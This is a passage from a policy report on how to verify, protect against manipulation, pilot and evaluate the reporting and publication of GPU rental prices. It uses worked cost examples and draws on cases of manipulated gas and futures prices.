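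Matching the two sides would catch that false price if Harbour also reports the deal or confirms Northgate's record. If only sellers have to report, the repository could ask a random sample of customers each month to confirm the price, quantity and signing date. Matching does not find a deal that both companies leave out. It also fails when both companies lie, as Dynegy and West Coast Power did.

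Invoices and bank records show whether the customer paid $3.40. They can still miss a refund that Northgate pays through another contract, for example by overpaying Harbour for consulting.

Usage meters can check reported quantities, but not prices. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* proposes capping the computing a seller can bill for at what its machines could physically supply. The paper applies this limit to ten servers, which could supply at most 42,840 of its units in a 30-day month. Their operator billed for 33,000, or 77% of the limit. Similarly, a neocloud with 1,000 H100s could supply at most 730,000 GPU-hours a month. If it reported 900,000, it would have invented some rentals or counted some chips twice. Low usage is much weaker evidence of false reporting, because customers who reserve chips pay for them even when the chips are idle.

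In an outlier review, software flags prices far from those of similar deals, and a staff member asks the seller to explain. This catches a price of $26.00, but it would probably miss a seller that added 20 cents to each of 50 contracts. It can also fail to detect missing reports, which distorted Wong's index even though every remaining price was genuine. Reviewers could look for sudden changes in the mix of sellers and contract types, although Wong did not test this.

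The regulator should record every inquiry about an outlier price, including those that find nothing wrong. GAO found that CFTC staff usually made no formal record of their questions to futures traders unless they saw signs of improper trading, so the agency could not fully show what its surveillance achieved. For compute, the records would also show how often flagged prices turn out to be correct. If nearly all of them are, the software is flagging too many deals.

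An audit goes deeper because the auditor picks contracts at random and reads the side letters, invoices and payments together, which gives a reasonable chance of finding a hidden refund. To find unreported deals, the auditor has to start with payments into the seller's accounts and look for each one in the repository. Audits are slow and expensive, and they can still miss a refund that passes through a company outside the auditor's reach.

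When a check finds a mistake, the publisher should correct the average and announce any large change. A seller that reports its own honest mistake promptly should not face a penalty, or it will have a reason to keep quiet. Futures exchanges need to decide in advance whether a correction changes payouts that traders have already received.

### Ways to manipulate a price

The easiest way to manipulate a rental price index is to change a posted rate. If one seller's advertised price has a 20% weight in the index, raising that price by 50 cents raises the index by 10 cents, even if no customer pays the new price. The index publisher can reduce this risk by using only prices at which customers have recently rented chips and by limiting each seller's weight.

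A seller can also move an index without changing any price. Suppose an index covers a marketplace with 4,000 H100s from Northgate at $2.40 and 6,000 from other sellers at $2.80, for an average of $2.64. If Northgate moves its chips to a marketplace the index doesn't cover, the average rises to $2.80. Northgate loses little, because it can still rent the chips out. Reports from every large marketplace would show where the chips went, and the index's publisher could keep each seller's weight fixed for a month.

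Sham deals between affiliates are closer to what happened in gas. Northgate might rent chips to a company with the same owner at $4.00 and secretly return the difference. The regulator can exclude deals between affiliates if it knows who owns them, but it is harder to spot a company that cooperates in the sham but has a different owner.

Holding back trades is the hardest method to prove. A neocloud that profits from a high index could agree to a cheap contract on the 28th and wait until after the month's settlement to sign it, without filing a false report. Regulators could look for sellers that repeatedly sign cheap contracts just after settlement. An index that averages prices over several weeks also reduces what sellers gain from a short delay.

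Traders can distort a price with real deals too. During the western energy crisis, the energy company Reliant often bought and sold many times as much gas as it needed at Topock, a delivery point on the California border. It traded in quick bursts that pushed the price up, then sold near the top. FERC's staff estimated that this trading raised the price at Topock by $8.54 per MMBtu in December 2000.

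The CFTC (2015) found that Total Gas & Power had tried to move monthly gas indexes at four trading hubs in 2011 and 2012. Its trades were real and made up a large share of the volume, even though it had no significant customer business or assets at those hubs. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Settles with Total Gas for Attempted Market Manipulation* (2015) reports that the company and a trader paid $3.6 million and were banned for two years from making certain fixed-price trades for the next month's gas. The ban applied during "bid-week", the end-of-month period that determined the index, at any hub where the company held financial contracts tied to that index.

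A similar ban would be awkward for a neocloud, whose customers need chips at the end of the month as much as at any other time. If the index excluded its deals instead, a seller with low prices could buy a few futures to get those prices removed. It would be better to make sellers disclose large futures positions to the regulator, which could then audit their deals first.

### What it costs to move an index by ten cents

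Each of CME's planned futures covers 730 GPU-hours. A trader who has bought 1,000 of them gains $73,000 if the index rises by 10 cents:

1,000 × 730 × $0.10 = $73,000

Suppose the trader is Northgate, which has a 20% weight in an index of listed prices. It raises its advertised price by 50 cents an hour, so 50 GPUs that it would have rented out at $2.60 an hour go unrented. If the futures settle on one day's index, the lost rentals cost $3,120 (50 × 24 × $2.60). If they settle on a month's average, Northgate has to keep its price up for 730 hours and loses $94,900, which is more than it gains. But if all its GPUs are already rented out, as was common in early 2026, the higher advertised price costs it nothing in either case.

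Now suppose the index is the average price of verified deals, weighted by GPU-hours. It covers V GPU-hours at an average of $2.60. To push it up, a trader rents another x GPU-hours at a premium of p dollars above that average. For a 10-cent increase, the trader's total overpayment is

p × x = $0.10 × (V + x)

The trader has to overpay by at least 10 cents for every GPU-hour already in the index, however large the premium. If V is 5 million and the premium is 50 cents, the trader must rent 1.25 million GPU-hours, or about 143 chips for a year, and overpay by $625,000. The trader loses that amount even if they can sublet all the chips at the market price.

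| Index | What the trader does | Cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed prices on one day | Raises an advertised price, leaving 50 GPUs empty | $3,120 | $69,880 |
| Listed prices over a month | Does the same for a month | $94,900 | −$21,900 |
| Listed prices, either period | Raises an advertised price with no GPUs free | $0 | $73,000 |
| Verified deals, 5 million GPU-hours | Overpays for real rentals | $625,000 | −$552,000 |
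| Verified deals, 500,000 GPU-hours | Overpays for real rentals | $62,500 | $10,500 |
| Verified deals, any volume | Overpays and secretly gets the money back | Close to $0 | Up to $73,000, if nobody finds out |

Verification therefore gives only partial protection against manipulation. An index of 500,000 GPU-hours, or about 57 chips on one-year contracts, would be worth manipulating even at full cost. With a larger futures position of about 8,600 contracts, the trader would break even on manipulating the index of 5 million GPU-hours. An exchange could prevent this by limiting each trader's position to a fraction of the GPU-hours behind the index. The CFTC has asked how to estimate the supply of compute when setting such limits.

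Audits are needed because of the secret refund. If an audit has a one-in-twenty chance of exposing it, the penalty has to exceed $1.46 million to make cheating for $73,000 unprofitable on average. *From Nominal Capacity* applies the same principle to sellers that exaggerate their computing power, setting the frequency of spot checks so that exaggeration is unprofitable on average. The gas penalties were well above $1.46 million, but they came after years of false reporting, so traders presumably thought the chance of detection was small.

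These invented examples leave out medians and outlier rules, which would make most manipulation more expensive. But the difference between listed prices and verified deals still matters for the futures now under review. CME Group (2026) says these futures will use Silicon Data's indexes of on-demand rental rates, but it is unclear how much of the indexes' data comes from listings.

### Measuring a pilot

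A regulator should choose its measures of success before a pilot starts. According to GAO, the CFTC lacked good measures of whether its enforcement deterred manipulation, and relied on substitutes such as growth in trading volume. Counting filed reports would be a similar mistake, because sellers can file thousands without any buyer getting a better price.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
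|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Reported GPU-hours ÷ all GPU-hours rented out | The total is an estimate, and the missing deals may be the cheapest |
| Price dispersion | Price range of the middle half of similar contracts ÷ their median price | It also falls when sellers coordinate |
| Small-buyer gap | Median price for small orders − median price for large ones | It also narrows when large buyers lose their discounts |
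| Sellers' margin | (Price − cost) ÷ price | It depends on how fast a seller writes off its chips |
| Cost per report | Spending by sellers, marketplaces and the regulator ÷ accepted reports | One marketplace report may cover thousands of rentals |

To estimate coverage, the regulator could ask a random sample of customers for their contracts and look for each one in the repository. If the sampled contracts total 10 million GPU-hours and the repository has records for 9.2 million of them, coverage is about 92%.

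Price dispersion should be measured across contracts signed in the same month, with the same chip version, region and interruption terms and similar sizes and lengths. If the middle half of those contracts cost between $2.40 and $2.90 and the median is $2.60, dispersion is the $0.50 range divided by the median, or 19%. The small-buyer gap should be measured across contracts matched in the same way, except on size. Otherwise, the gap might only reflect small customers' preference for shorter contracts.

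Margins will cause the most argument. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and is rented around the clock. Spreading that cost over four years adds 86 cents to each hour, compared with 57 cents over six years. At a rental price of $2.60 an hour, the difference changes the margin by 11 percentage points. The regulator should require every seller to use the same method and focus more on changes in margins than on their level.

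### Publishing one chip at a time

The pilot should start with at least six months of confidential reports on every chip, to give researchers the pre-publication prices they lacked in Denmark. The regulator could then publish H100 prices for a year while keeping H200 prices confidential. As with the phases of TRACE, researchers would estimate the effect of publication by comparing price changes for the two chips.

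This comparison works only if the two chips' prices would otherwise have moved together. The first six months provide a partial test, but a new generation of chips could still lower one model's price more than the other's. Using several pairs, such as the H100 with the H200 and the B200 with the B300, and randomly choosing which chip in each pair goes first would reduce that risk. Some risk would remain because a compute pilot might cover only ten chip models, whereas TRACE covered thousands of bonds. Researchers could also compare regions and contract lengths, but a shortage of H100s would affect many of those groups at once.

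Spillovers can hide a real benefit. Suppose publication cuts H100 prices by 8%, and customers who want H200s use the published H100 prices to negotiate 3% off. The comparison would show a benefit of only 5 percentage points, although both groups gained. Bessembinder and colleagues found signs of such a spillover in bonds.

Sellers could also make publication look harmful when it isn't. A neocloud might charge a customer more for H100s, whose prices are public, and give the money back as a discount on H200s. Publication would then seem to have raised H100 prices, even though the customer's total bill was the same. Reports that list bundled discounts would reveal this.

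The H200 is a good comparison because it is the chip most like the H100, so the same events affect both. That similarity also makes it the most exposed to spillovers from publishing H100 trade data. A regulator should therefore also compare the H100 with less similar chips, such as gaming cards. If H200 prices fall soon after publication starts and gaming-card prices don't, a spillover is one likely reason.

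### Deciding what to do with the results

The regulator should announce in advance which results would lead to which decisions. The percentages here are starting points.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Coverage is at least 90%, small buyers pay at least 2% less than the comparison suggests, and margins don't rise | Publish prices for more chips |
| Small buyers gain, but companies partway through a large purchase pay more for the rest | Delay or blur the large deals and keep publishing the small ones |
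| Coverage is below 90%, or audits find many false prices | Pause the expansion and fix the reporting |
| Dispersion falls while prices and margins rise against the comparison | Stop publishing, but keep the confidential reports |
| Small buyers gain nothing after an extended pilot, and the regulator makes little use of the confidential data | Repeal the rule |

A longer delay is the wrong answer to signs of coordination, as the Danish concrete case showed.

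Cost alone probably won't decide whether reporting is worthwhile for H100s. A 1% saving on a $2.60-an-hour rental is 2.6 cents per GPU-hour, and marketplaces might spend 0.1 to 0.9 cents per GPU-hour on reporting. For a gaming card at 30 cents an hour, a 1% saving is only 0.3 cents, so reporting could cost more than it saves.

With so few chip models, the pilot could well produce an unclear result, which should lead to a longer pilot instead of automatic expansion. A pilot run during a shortage also can't show how sellers would behave with half-empty data centres. Coordination can take years to develop, as it did among Perth's petrol stations, which took twelve years to learn to coordinate. The regulator should therefore keep measuring margins after the pilot ends, and the law should let it stop publication quickly without a new act of Congress.
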